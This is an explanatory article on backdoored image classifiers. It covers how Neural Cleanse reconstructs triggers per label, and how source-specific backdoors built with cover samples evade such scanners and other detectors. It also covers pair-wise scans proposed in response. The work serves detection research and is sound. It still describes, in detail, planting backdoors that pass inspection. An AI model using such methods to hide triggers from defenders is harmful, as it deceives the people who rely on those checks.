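# Source-specific backdoors and scanners that look for one outlying target label

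## Backdoors and the smallest-trigger test

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are best studied in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. There the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Since 2019, one influential family of scanners has searched trained classifiers for backdoors by reconstructing, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give pictures that label. The scanners treat an unusually small pattern as a sign of tampering. This works best when the trigger acts on pictures of every class. A source-specific backdoor acts only on pictures from classes the attacker picked. Researchers disagree about whether the scanners simply fail against it, whether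 a wider search repairs them, or whether defenders need a different kind of evidence.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A modern image classifier is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable weights. For each picture, it computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. Engineers train the network by running it on many labelled pictures, using a loss function to measure how far its scores are from the correct labels, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

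Anyone who can tamper with a network's labelled training pictures can teach it a second behaviour alongside the intended one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with American street signs. Its classifier read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. The method was training-set poisoning, which means adding pictures that carry the trigger (here, the sticker) and a false label. "Stop sign" is the source class, the true class of the pictures the trigger affects, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label those pictures receive. With a yellow Post-it note as the trigger, accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one per cent.

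That small loss makes the attack hard to notice. A customer who has paid someone else to train a network will normally test it on held-out pictures and accept it if it is accurate enough. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so a backdoored network passes.

### What the defender can see

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, describe a post-training scenario in which the defender has the trained network and an independent set of clean, labelled images from the same domain, but not the training data. Their examples are the user of a phone app that contains a classifier and the owner of an old system whose training data has been lost. The defender doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, what its trigger looks like or what its target label is.

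A defender who has only the finished network cannot search the training set for mislabelled pictures or look for odd clusters in how the network represents them. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the only evidence after training is the imprint that the backdoor has left on the weights. TrojAI, a research programme launched in 2019 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, concentrated on finished models because this situation is common. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

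The defender's one real advantage is access to the weights. A computer can use them to calculate how a slight change to any pixel would affect any label's score, then follow those gradients to search for a trigger instead of guessing. The search needs few images. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20 clean images per class.

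### Reconstructing a trigger for each label

Most later work builds on the scanner *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. In a clean network, moving every image from its own region into the region of label A takes a large change. In a backdoored network, a smaller change is enough for the target label, because adding the trigger moves any image into that label's region. Neural Cleanse therefore measures, for each label, the smallest change that moves all the other images into its region.

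To make "change" precise, Wang and colleagues write the act of stamping a pattern onto an image x as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ is the pattern, a full-sized image of colour values, and m is a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern completely replaces pixels where m is 1 and leaves them unchanged where m is 0. A real sticker would have a mask of only zeros and ones, but allowing values in between makes the formula smooth, which gradient methods require.

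For a candidate label y, the scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The network f stays fixed throughout, and only m and Δ vary. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the stamped images the label y. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its entries, and for a mask of zeros and ones that is just the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ sets the trade between the two. If it is too low the pattern spreads over the picture, and if it is too high the pattern shrinks until it stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the run so that more than 99 per cent of the clean images still flip.

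This procedure is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse repeats it once for every label, so a network with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers, each with a norm. Most of them are the smallest patterns that cause errors in parts of the network that nobody has backdoored.

The reconstructed trigger need not look like the attacker's. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, each triggered by a white square covering about one per cent of the image. The other two came from the inventors of the "Trojan Attack", which designs the trigger around particular neurons.

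| Network | Labels | Norm of the attacker's trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In every row, the reconstructed trigger is smaller than the original. The optimisation drops pixels that the network did not learn to rely on, and in the two Trojan networks it found patterns that differ from the original in position and shape but cause the same behaviour.

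### The premise

Write δ(all→i) for the smallest change that sends inputs of every class to label i, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger, whose target is t. Neural Cleanse rests on this inequality:

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(all→i), taken over every label i other than t

The left half is almost a matter of logic. If the trigger sends every input to t, it is one of the changes the search covers, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. This half can fail only if the optimiser misses the solution. The right half rests on two empirical assumptions: that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, and that the classes without a backdoor lie far enough apart that no small pattern can move every input into one of them.

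Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by enlarging the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, which takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, the norm of the trigger recovered for the target label no longer stood out from the others once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. Larger triggers could be detected when the network had more labels. On YouTube Face, they could still detect triggers covering 39 per cent of the image, compared with at most 18 per cent in the network that classifies the ten digits.

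### The anomaly index

"Far below" needs a number. Neural Cleanse takes the median of all the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, and then the median of those distances. This last figure is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a label is

index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 rescales the MAD to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The index is then roughly the number of standard deviations between a label's norm and the median. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose norm is below the median.

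As an invented example, suppose a ten-label classifier has a backdoor whose trigger works on every class. Inversion gives a norm of 30 for the target label and 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110 for the other nine. The median norm is 99. The distances from that median are 69 for the target and 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11 for the others, and the median distance is 4. The target's index is therefore 69 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 11.6. The label with the next smallest norm, 90, has an index of about 1.5 and passes.

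An outlier hardly changes the median, but it shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can make it harder to detect. Here, the target's value of 30 would lower the mean to 93 and raise the standard deviation to nearly 22, so the target would be less than three standard deviations from the mean.

The same example shows how tight the threshold is. If the 30 were 99, as it might be in a clean network, the median would be 99.5, the MAD would fall to 3, and the label with norm 90 would have an index of 2.1. The scanner would flag that label, though its norm is less than ten per cent below the median and the network has no backdoor. The index measures distance relative to the spread of the other labels' norms, so when those norms cluster closely, a modest difference can exceed the threshold.

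Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that an individual label has a more than 95 per cent probability of being an outlier. A normal distribution leaves about 2.3 per cent of its points more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would produce about 29 false alarms among 1,283 labels. In the backdoored YouTube Face network, they found 23 wrongly flagged labels in addition to the correct one. But the index for the clean version of that network stayed below 2, so the normal distribution is at best a rough guide to how these norms are distributed.

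### How well it works when the premise holds

In its original test, the method gave all six backdoored networks an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts an index below 2. The result held when Wang and colleagues used half of the test images instead of the training images from the main experiments. This matters because the post-training defender would not have the training images.

Later work found the separation less reliable, even for triggers that act on every class. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained clean and backdoored versions of four large network designs on two datasets. The trigger covered 3.5 per cent of the image, and the attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored network correctly in only one of the eight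 combinations of design and dataset. It flagged both networks in two combinations and neither in the other five. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract features of deep networks make the trigger harder to reconstruct.

They also proved that the index is useless for a classifier with two labels. Two norms are always equally far from their midpoint, so the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are. The index needs many clean labels to compare an infected one against, and Wang and colleagues saw this too when they planted many backdoors in one network. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs were targets, the index could no longer reliably identify them, even though inversion still worked and every infected label had a smaller norm than every clean one.

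The general approach is still in use. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies the per-class comparison to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after a service provider has adapted it for a customer. It optimises one trigger of bounded strength for each class, using about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's own domain, and reports a backdoor if one class's anomaly score is an outlier. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* identifies two weaknesses of such per-class statistics. An attacker who poisons very little data may leave too faint a signal to detect, and a class with strong features of its own can look suspicious in a clean model.

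### Universal and source-specific backdoors

A universal backdoor's trigger works on inputs from every class, while a source-specific backdoor's trigger works only on inputs from chosen source classes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes a corrupt system administrator for the chief executive when the administrator wears the trigger, but still identifies everyone else correctly when they wear it. Attackers restrict the backdoor to the source classes by adding cover samples, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

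The two types are the ends of a range. With K classes and one target, an attack can have from 1 to K − 1 source classes, and Xiang and colleagues designed their detector without assuming a particular number. The smallest-trigger test, however, assumes that the trigger moves inputs from all other classes to the target. If it moves only some classes, it no longer solves the problem that the scanner solves for each label, so its size is no longer an upper bound on the norm the scanner finds for the target. Wang and colleagues recognized this when they published Neural Cleanse and suggested inverting a trigger for each pair of source and target classes instead.

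The vocabulary is not settled, and the same distinction appears under at least four pairs of names.

| Work | Trigger works on every class | Trigger works on chosen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*Neural Cleanse*) | complete | partial, source-label-specific |
| Tang and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues | source-agnostic | source-specific |
| Shen and colleagues | universal | label-specific |
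| Reese and colleagues | global | class-conditional |

The term "label-specific" has been used for two different kinds of backdoor. Shen and colleagues use it for a trigger that redirects one "victim" class, their term for a source class. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), by Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different team from that of Neural Cleanse, uses it for an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger moves each input to the label after its own (class 0 to class 1, class 1 to class 2 and so on). This trigger acts on every class, and the target depends on the input's class. The paper's detector, FeatureRE, caught nine of ten such networks and raised one false alarm on ten clean ones. That experiment did not test source-specific backdoors, so its result is not evidence about them.

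"Attack success rate" is similarly ambiguous. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it over triggered images from all classes except the target. Xiang and colleagues compute it over the source classes alone, which is the definition used here. The non-source trigger rate is the share of triggered images from the remaining classes that also receive the target label. Suppose a ten-class network has one source class, and the trigger always works on that class and never on any other. With equal numbers of test images per class, the attack success rate is 100 per cent by Xiang and colleagues' definition and 11 per cent by Guo, Tondi and Barni's.

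## The case that source-specific triggers defeat the test

Tang and colleagues make the strongest case against the smallest-trigger test. They argue that Neural Cleanse and several other detectors of its time depend on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture, and that an attacker can easily build a backdoor whose trigger doesn't. Their demonstration, the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), only requires the attacker to supply some of the training pictures, with no access to the training process.

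### How cover samples tie the trigger to a class

Tang and colleagues found that poisoning only one class is not enough to make a trigger work on that class alone. They stamped a small box on 200 images of a single traffic sign, gave them a false label and added them to the German traffic-sign dataset (GTSRB), where they made up 0.5 per cent of the training set. The network trained on this data gave the false label to more than half of all triggered images, whichever sign they showed. The researchers also stamped the box on random images that belonged to no class, and the network gave the false label to at least 98.7 per cent of them.

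One would expect this from the training data. Every training picture with the box on it has the target label, so training does not penalise the network for learning the rule "box means target", which is simpler than a rule that also takes the sign into account.

Cover samples add that penalty. They are pictures from other classes that have the same box on them but keep their correct labels. A network that follows the simple rule gets them wrong, so training pushes it towards a more complicated rule, in which the box means "target" only when the picture also shows the source class. When cover samples made up 1 per cent of the training set, fewer than 5 per cent of triggered images from outside the source class still received the target label.

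Tang and colleagues planted four different triggers in four traffic-sign networks without harming ordinary accuracy. The infected networks classified between 96.1 and 96.6 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 96.4 per cent for an uninfected network. Three of the triggers worked on more than 98 per cent of source-class images, and the fourth worked on 82 per cent.

### Why the target label stops standing out

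Wang and colleagues reached their bound on the target's norm, δ(all→t) ≤ |T|, in two steps. The first concerns one class at a time. If s is a class on which the trigger T works and t is the target, then

δ(s→t) ≤ |T|

because the trigger is itself a change that moves pictures of s to t. This holds for a source-specific backdoor too. The second step extends the bound from one class to all of them, on the grounds that a trigger is meant to work on any input. Cover samples make that step invalid.

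The search that the scanner runs for each label depends on the class that is hardest to move. A pattern that sends every class to t also sends any single class i to t, so for every i

δ(all→t) ≥ δ(i→t)

The left side is therefore at least as large as the largest value on the right. A well-confined backdoor lowers δ(s→t) and should leave the values for the other classes about the same as in a clean network. A single class on which the trigger does nothing can then keep the target's norm at an ordinary size. A 43-label network with one source class and one target has 41 such classes.

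The scanner also requires a trigger to flip more than 99 per cent of the clean images to the target label. With equal numbers of images per class, each of the 42 classes other than the target supplies 2.4 per cent of them, so even a trigger that flipped every image in 41 of those classes would reach only 97.6 per cent. The attacker's trigger flips the source class and little else, so the search rejects it and continues to a larger pattern.

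Lowering the share of images that a trigger must flip does not obviously help. Wang and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to the exact figure, but they were looking for triggers that work on every class. To accept a trigger that works on only one source class, the scanner would have to lower the threshold to about 2.4 per cent of the images. The search could then meet the threshold for any label by flipping the few images already closest to that label, so the patterns for clean labels would shrink too.

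The ten-label example shows the effect on the anomaly index. There, a trigger that worked on every class gave the target a norm of 30 and an index of 11.6. Now suppose that the same trigger works on only one class, and that the smallest pattern moving all nine other classes to the target has a norm of 92. The ten norms are 90, 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. Their median is still 99 and the median distance from it is still 4, so the target's index is

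7 / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 1.2

The target label's index is below the threshold of 2, so the scanner passes the network. The clean label with a norm of 90 has an index of 1.5 and looks more suspicious than the target. The trigger of size 30 still works on every picture of the source class, but those pictures are only a ninth of the images used in the search.

Tang and colleagues tested five infected networks and found that Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers with smaller norms when a larger share of all triggered images was classified as the target. Once that share reached 50 per cent, the norm fell below the first quartile of the norms for clean labels. The researchers count this as an outlier, which is a lenient standard because a quarter of the clean labels also fall below the first quartile. The trend still supports their explanation. It also implies that a source-specific trigger could remain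 detectable if it also works on many images from other classes.

A trigger that works unreliably within each class should cause the same difficulty, because its success rate also falls below 99 per cent. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that the unusually small norm disappears when the trigger works less consistently.

### The test on traffic signs

To measure the failure, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 infected networks on GTSRB. They made each of the 43 signs a target and used 32 triggers per target, placing each of four patterns in eight random positions. Every backdoor had one source class and two cover classes. They used Wang and colleagues' network design for traffic signs and ran that group's original scanner code with its usual threshold of 2.

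Each network has 43 labels, one of them the true target, so the scanner gave 59,168 verdicts.

| | True target labels | Normal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (index above 2) | 89 | 3,096 |
| Not flagged | 1,287 | 54,696 |
| Total | 1,376 | 57,792 |

The scanner flagged 89 of the 1,376 targets, a recall of 6.5 per cent. It flagged normal labels 5.4 per cent of the time, and at that rate it would have flagged about 74 of the targets by chance. Of all the labels it flagged, 2.8 per cent were targets (its precision), only slightly more than the 2.3 per cent expected from picking one of the 43 labels at random.

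A different threshold would not have helped. Tang and colleagues also set the threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the targets. The scanner then flagged 9.4 per cent of normal labels with universal backdoors on the same dataset, but 95.3 per cent with TaCT, which is no better than flagging 95 per cent of all labels at random.

The result was similar on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained 320 networks on it with TaCT, and 92.5 per cent of normal labels were flagged at the same detection rate, compared with 5.4 per cent for universal backdoors. Both datasets consist of small images, and the networks were small too. Tang and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, so they had an interest in seeing the older ones fail. But an unlucky choice of settings would probably not produce a gap this large.

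### Right about the network, wrong about the label

These figures measure how often the scanner names the target label. A buyer may only want to know whether the network contains a backdoor, and the same scan can score much better on that question.

The scanner raised 3,185 flags across 1,376 networks, an average of 2.3 per network. If each label had been flagged independently at the overall rate, about 91 per cent of the networks would have had at least one flag. Flags probably cluster in some networks, which would lower that figure, but the scanner would still correctly call many infected networks backdoored. That verdict would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean 43-label network with the same rate of false flags would receive it just as often. Tang and colleagues counted flags only in infected networks, so their count doesn't show how often clean ones would be flagged.

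*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports an attack with a single source class and target label 7. Neural Cleanse correctly detected that the network was backdoored, but it flagged labels 0, 1 and 2 as targets and missed label 7.

Finding the right label matters if the defender wants to repair the network. Wang and colleagues did not regard a few wrongly flagged labels as a problem, because those labels are easier to attack than the rest and the repair method patches every flagged label. That reasoning works when the flagged labels include the true target, but in the TaCT test they did not include it for 93.5 per cent of the networks. Repairing those networks based on the flagged labels would retrain them on patterns for the wrong targets and might leave the backdoor in place.

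Scoring a scanner fairly on whole networks requires clean networks as well as backdoored ones, and a limit on false alarms. *FreeEagle* (2023), which proposes a rival detector, reports such a test. Its researchers trained thousands of clean and backdoored networks. For each setting, they used 30 per cent of the networks to choose a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of the clean ones, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse caught. A "patch" trigger covers a small area of the picture, and a "blended" trigger is a faint pattern mixed into a large part of it.

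| Dataset | Patch, universal | Patch, source-specific | Blended, universal | Blended, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (43 labels) | 100% | 21% | 100% | 33% |
| ImageNet subset (20 labels) | 75% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 90% | 7% | 70% | 2% |
| MNIST (10 labels) | 83% | 23% | 90% | 13% |

Detection fell sharply in every row, so the failure goes beyond naming the wrong label, but it was less complete than in the TaCT test. A scanner guessing at random would catch about 5 per cent of backdoored networks at this false-alarm limit. Neural Cleanse did clearly better than that on traffic signs and handwritten digits, but no better on the two sets of photographs. Some of the triggers may have worked outside their source classes and left a trace that the scanner could detect. Much like Tang and colleagues, *FreeEagle* explains the overall drop by noting that Neural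 Cleanse looks for a pattern that misdirects any sample, which a source-specific backdoor need not create.

The paper's third kind of trigger, a colour filter over the whole image, shows why the universal results matter as a baseline. In the digit networks, Neural Cleanse detected 28 per cent of the source-specific filter backdoors, its best source-specific score on that dataset, but only 32 per cent of the universal ones. The scanner was already doing badly before the attacker restricted the source class, because a filter is not a small pattern.

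### What changes inside the network

Tang and colleagues also offer an explanation that covers more than one scanner. A network reduces a picture to a list of numbers, called the picture's representation, just before it computes its scores. They collected the representations of all images that a network assigned to the target label and plotted them along the two directions in which the representations varied most.

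With a universal backdoor, the plot shows genuine pictures of the target class in one group and triggered pictures in another. Triggered pictures from two different source classes overlap, which suggests that the trigger largely determines the representation. With TaCT, the triggered pictures mix with the genuine ones. The network's output must now depend on the picture's content as well as the trigger, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation.

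The plots show only two of the representation's many dimensions, so pictures that overlap in them may still differ in other directions. They evidently do, because SCAn, Tang and colleagues' own detector, separates them using statistics drawn from all the classes. The argument about pattern sizes is enough to make the case against Neural Cleanse without the plots, but the plots give a reason to expect other detectors to fail as well.

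Three of the detectors performed much worse against TaCT, a source-specific backdoor attack, than against universal backdoors. STRIP blends an incoming picture with others and treats it as triggered if the label hardly changes. SentiNet cuts out the region that drives the network's decision and pastes it onto other pictures to see whether their labels change. Activation Clustering tries to split the representations within each class into two groups. All three work best when the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. On GTSRB, with each detector set to catch 95 per cent of attacks, the false-alarm rates were below 2 per cent for universal backdoors and between 75 and 83 per cent for TaCT.

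STRIP and Activation Clustering did better on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of about 21 per cent each. Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's improvement to the smaller number of classes. STRIP blends each input with randomly chosen pictures, and with ten classes, more of those pictures come from the source class, where the trigger still works. When they let STRIP use only source-class pictures, which a real defender would not know to do, its false-alarm rate on the traffic signs was still 54 per cent.

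### What recent papers add

The search for one outlying class has since spread to language models, as in *CSO-LLM* (2026). But recent papers contain less new evidence on source-specific backdoors than their tables suggest.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) compares detectors on backdoors that have every class as a source and on backdoors that have only one. It takes most of its figures from *FreeEagle*, including every entry for Neural Cleanse, so the two papers count as one measurement. *DeBackdoor* also reports that the outlier assumption failed on the networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, but those networks do not isolate the effect of restricting the source class.

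In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results that are less damaging to the test. Under the BadNets attack, a modified version of Neural Cleanse identified 70 per cent of the infected classes in their traffic-sign networks and 99 per cent in their digit networks. They write that they made this attack source-specific, but the results are labelled only "BadNets", so it is unclear whether these scores come from the source-specific version. They also give the attack's success rate, 100 per cent in both cases, but not the non-source trigger rate, which would show how confined the trigger was. The scores would seriously challenge Tang and colleagues' result if these networks contained well-confined backdoors, but the paper doesn't report enough to show that they did.

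*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a related failure with backdoors that send different classes to different targets. When there was a single target, the trigger Neural Cleanse reconstructed for it had a norm far below the others, and the scanner found the backdoor. With more than one target, the norms were similar across all classes, and the scanner classified the network as clean. These backdoors are not source-specific in the usual sense, because the trigger affects every class. But each target receives only some of the classes, so a search for one pattern that sends everything to that target has the same difficulty as it does with a source-specific trigger.

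### The reply from the test's inventors

In 2019, Wang and colleagues noted that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes to avoid detection, and said that their existing method would struggle with such "partial" backdoors. Defenders of Neural Cleanse can therefore argue that Tang and colleagues tested the scanner on a problem its designers had already excluded.

The reply is accurate, and the original results still stand because they concerned universal backdoors. But it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a network. The attacker chooses the type of backdoor and the defender doesn't know which type to expect, so a clean result from the per-label scan can at most rule out the universal kind. Wang and colleagues called partial backdoors "less powerful", and they do affect fewer pictures. But an attacker who wants one administrator to pass as the chief executive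 loses nothing if the trigger fails for everybody else, and may prefer it that way. Tang and colleagues added to the earlier warning by giving a simple way to build such a backdoor and measuring how badly the scanner then performs.

The failure of the per-label comparison does not show that trigger inversion fails in general. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods reached acceptable scores in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, although that count does not separate source-specific triggers from universal ones. The bound for a single source class still holds under TaCT, so a search limited to pictures of that class can find a pattern no larger than the trigger. The pair-by-pair search that Wang and colleagues suggested relies on this. They reported one successful trial, on a digit network with a single infected pair, and left a detailed evaluation to future work.

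## The case for testing every source-target pair

A pair scan still uses trigger inversion and the outlier test, but it looks for an unusually small trigger among source-target pairs rather than among labels. A ten-label classifier has 90 source-target pairs, and a 43-label classifier has 1,806.

Wang and colleagues proposed a pair scan that needs only a slight change to Neural Cleanse. For each pair, the optimiser uses only clean images of the source class, so the pattern it finds only has to work on that class. The scanner then applies the same outlier rule as before to the L1 norms of all the patterns. They reported that detection and repair both succeeded in their one trial, on handwritten digits, but gave no trigger sizes, anomaly index or result for a clean network. The trial shows that a pair scan can work, but not how often it does or how many pairs without a backdoor it would flag.

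### Why single source classes are enough

An attacker can restrict a trigger to any set of source classes, so a scan of single source-target pairs may seem to test too little. With K classes, each target has 2^(K−1) − 1 possible source sets. That is 511 per target in a ten-label network and about 4.4 trillion in a 43-label one, which is far too many to test.

The scan can ignore sets of source classes because the bound δ(s→t) ≤ |T| holds for each true source class separately. A backdoor with five source classes therefore produces five pairs with small triggers, and the scanner has to detect only one. In the ten-label example, the per-label search found a trigger of norm 92 for the target, but a search restricted to the source class can't return a norm above 30 unless the optimiser fails.

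The trigger does not have to work on every image of the source class. A scanner can look for the smallest pattern that flips some fraction π of the class, and the bound holds for any trigger whose attack success rate is at least π. If π is 0.8, the bound would cover even the weakest of Tang and colleagues' four traffic-sign triggers, which worked on 82 per cent of source-class images.

The same reasoning applies to some attacks with many targets. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) considers a trigger that moves each class to the next one and treats this attack as K attacks that share a pattern but have one source-target pair each.

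The other half of the argument is weaker for pairs than for labels. Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that no small pattern moves all the other classes into a clean label. A pair scan relies on the stronger assumption that no small pattern moves most of one class into another. Moving one class never takes a larger change than moving all the others, so norms for clean pairs are lower than norms for clean labels, and some pairs of similar classes may have very low ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoored pair still stands out.

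### Searching for a common perturbation

Xiang and colleagues expected a backdoored source-target pair to stand out because it needs an unusually small change to the images. Earlier research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier err, had found that one shared alteration must be much larger to make the classifier mislabel every image in a class than an alteration that works on a single image. A backdoor is an exception because its trigger is a small change that works on most of a class.

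Their detector looks for triggers too faint for people to see. It models a trigger as a perturbation v, an array of numbers added to the pixel values of an image, with any result outside the valid range clipped back into it. For each pair (s, t), the detector looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise ‖v‖, subject to: at least a fraction π of the clean images of class s receive label t once v is added

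The size ‖v‖ is normally the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Unlike Neural Cleanse's formula, this one has no mask, so the perturbation can change every pixel as long as it stays faint.

Gradient methods can't work on the constraint directly, because the number of flipped images changes in jumps. The detector instead raises the average probability that the network gives to label t. It starts with v at zero and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises this probability fastest, stopping when the number of images that receive label t reaches π. The perturbation tends to grow with each step, so stopping early keeps it small without a size penalty, and there is no weight λ to tune.

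This procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. Xiang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because the scan only requires the perturbation found for a backdoored pair to be much smaller than those found for the rest. Detection rates were nearly the same with two other versions of the objective, one that drops images already flipped and one that drops images the network misclassified to begin with. The fraction π also mattered little. On one group of backdoored networks, detection never fell below 80 per cent for any value from 0.4 to 0.9.

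The search can also find something much smaller than the attacker's trigger. In one experiment, the researchers planted a trigger with an L2 norm of 1.2, close to the average of 1.24 that clean pairs required. The search returned a fainter copy of the same pattern, with a norm of about 0.10, and the detector identified the backdoor in all 25 networks. Had the search returned the full-strength trigger, the backdoored pair would have looked ordinary. The trigger's size is only an upper limit on the size of what the search finds, and a network can learn to respond to a much weaker signal than the one in its training data.

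### From ninety sizes to one verdict

The detector could apply Neural Cleanse's anomaly index to the pairs, as Wang and colleagues suggested. Xiang and colleagues instead use a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the network has no backdoor.

They first replace each size with its reciprocal, r = 1/‖v‖, so that the most suspicious pair has the largest value. Otherwise the suspicious values would lie close to zero, where they would be harder to distinguish from the rest. Then they fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the reciprocals of pairs they can assume are clean.

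The detector assumes that a backdoor has only one target class, so at most K − 1 source-target pairs can belong to it, one for each possible source. It therefore sets aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals and uses the remaining (K − 1)² for the fit. In a ten-label network, it sets aside 9 of the 90 and uses 81.

In a clean network, however, those nine values are just the upper end of the normal spread. A curve fitted to the other 81 as if nothing larger could occur would have too thin a tail, and the largest reciprocal of a clean network would look like an anomaly. The detector therefore fits a conditional distribution. If c is the smallest of the nine values set aside, g is the Gamma density and G(c) is the probability of a value below c, the fit uses

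g(r) / G(c), for r below c

This describes how values below the cutoff c should be spread, without implying that none fall above it. The best-fitting parameters then determine the whole curve, including the part above c.

The last step compares the largest reciprocal, r_max, with that curve. One clean pair has a probability G(r_max) of falling below r_max. If the pairs are independent, all K(K − 1) of them fall below it with that probability raised to the power K(K − 1), so the probability that at least one clean pair is as extreme as r_max is

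p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The detector reports a backdoor if p is below a chosen threshold, normally 0.05, and names the pair with the largest reciprocal.

Suppose that a single clean pair in a ten-label network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a reciprocal as large as r_max. The scan tests 90 pairs, so the probability that at least one does is p = 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086. This is above the 0.05 threshold, so the network passes. If the chance for a single pair is one in ten thousand, p is about 0.009 and the detector reports a backdoor. The threshold corresponds to a single-pair probability of about 0.00057.

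The requirement becomes stricter as the number of labels grows. In a 43-label network, a tail probability of one in ten thousand gives p of about 0.17, so the same evidence is no longer significant. Neural Cleanse doesn't make a comparable adjustment and uses a threshold of 2 for both ten labels and 1,283. The pair detector also has more data for estimating what is normal. In a ten-label network it has 81 values, while Neural Cleanse has nine clean labels.

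The p-value is reliable only if the fitted curve is accurate. The sizes in a real network may not follow a Gamma distribution, and the pairs are probably not independent, since nine of them share each target. Tests on clean networks would show how much this matters.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

In the August 2020 version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues compared their detector with Neural Cleanse on four groups of 25 networks that they trained on CIFAR-10. The first group was clean. In the second, the trigger changed four pixels and the only source class was automobiles. The third and fourth groups used a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, which changed each affected pixel by about half a per cent of the full brightness range. The third group's only source class was automobiles, while the fourth used all nine non-target classes.

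The backdoors had average attack success rates between 97 and 99 per cent, and the backdoored networks' accuracy on clean images was within half a percentage point of the clean networks'. Each detector had 100 clean images per class. The table gives the share of backdoored networks each detector caught and, in the last column, the share of clean networks it correctly passed.

| Detector | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean networks |
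|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair detector, main version | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse, default | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Neural Cleanse, λ reduced to 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 norm | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, half the images must flip | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

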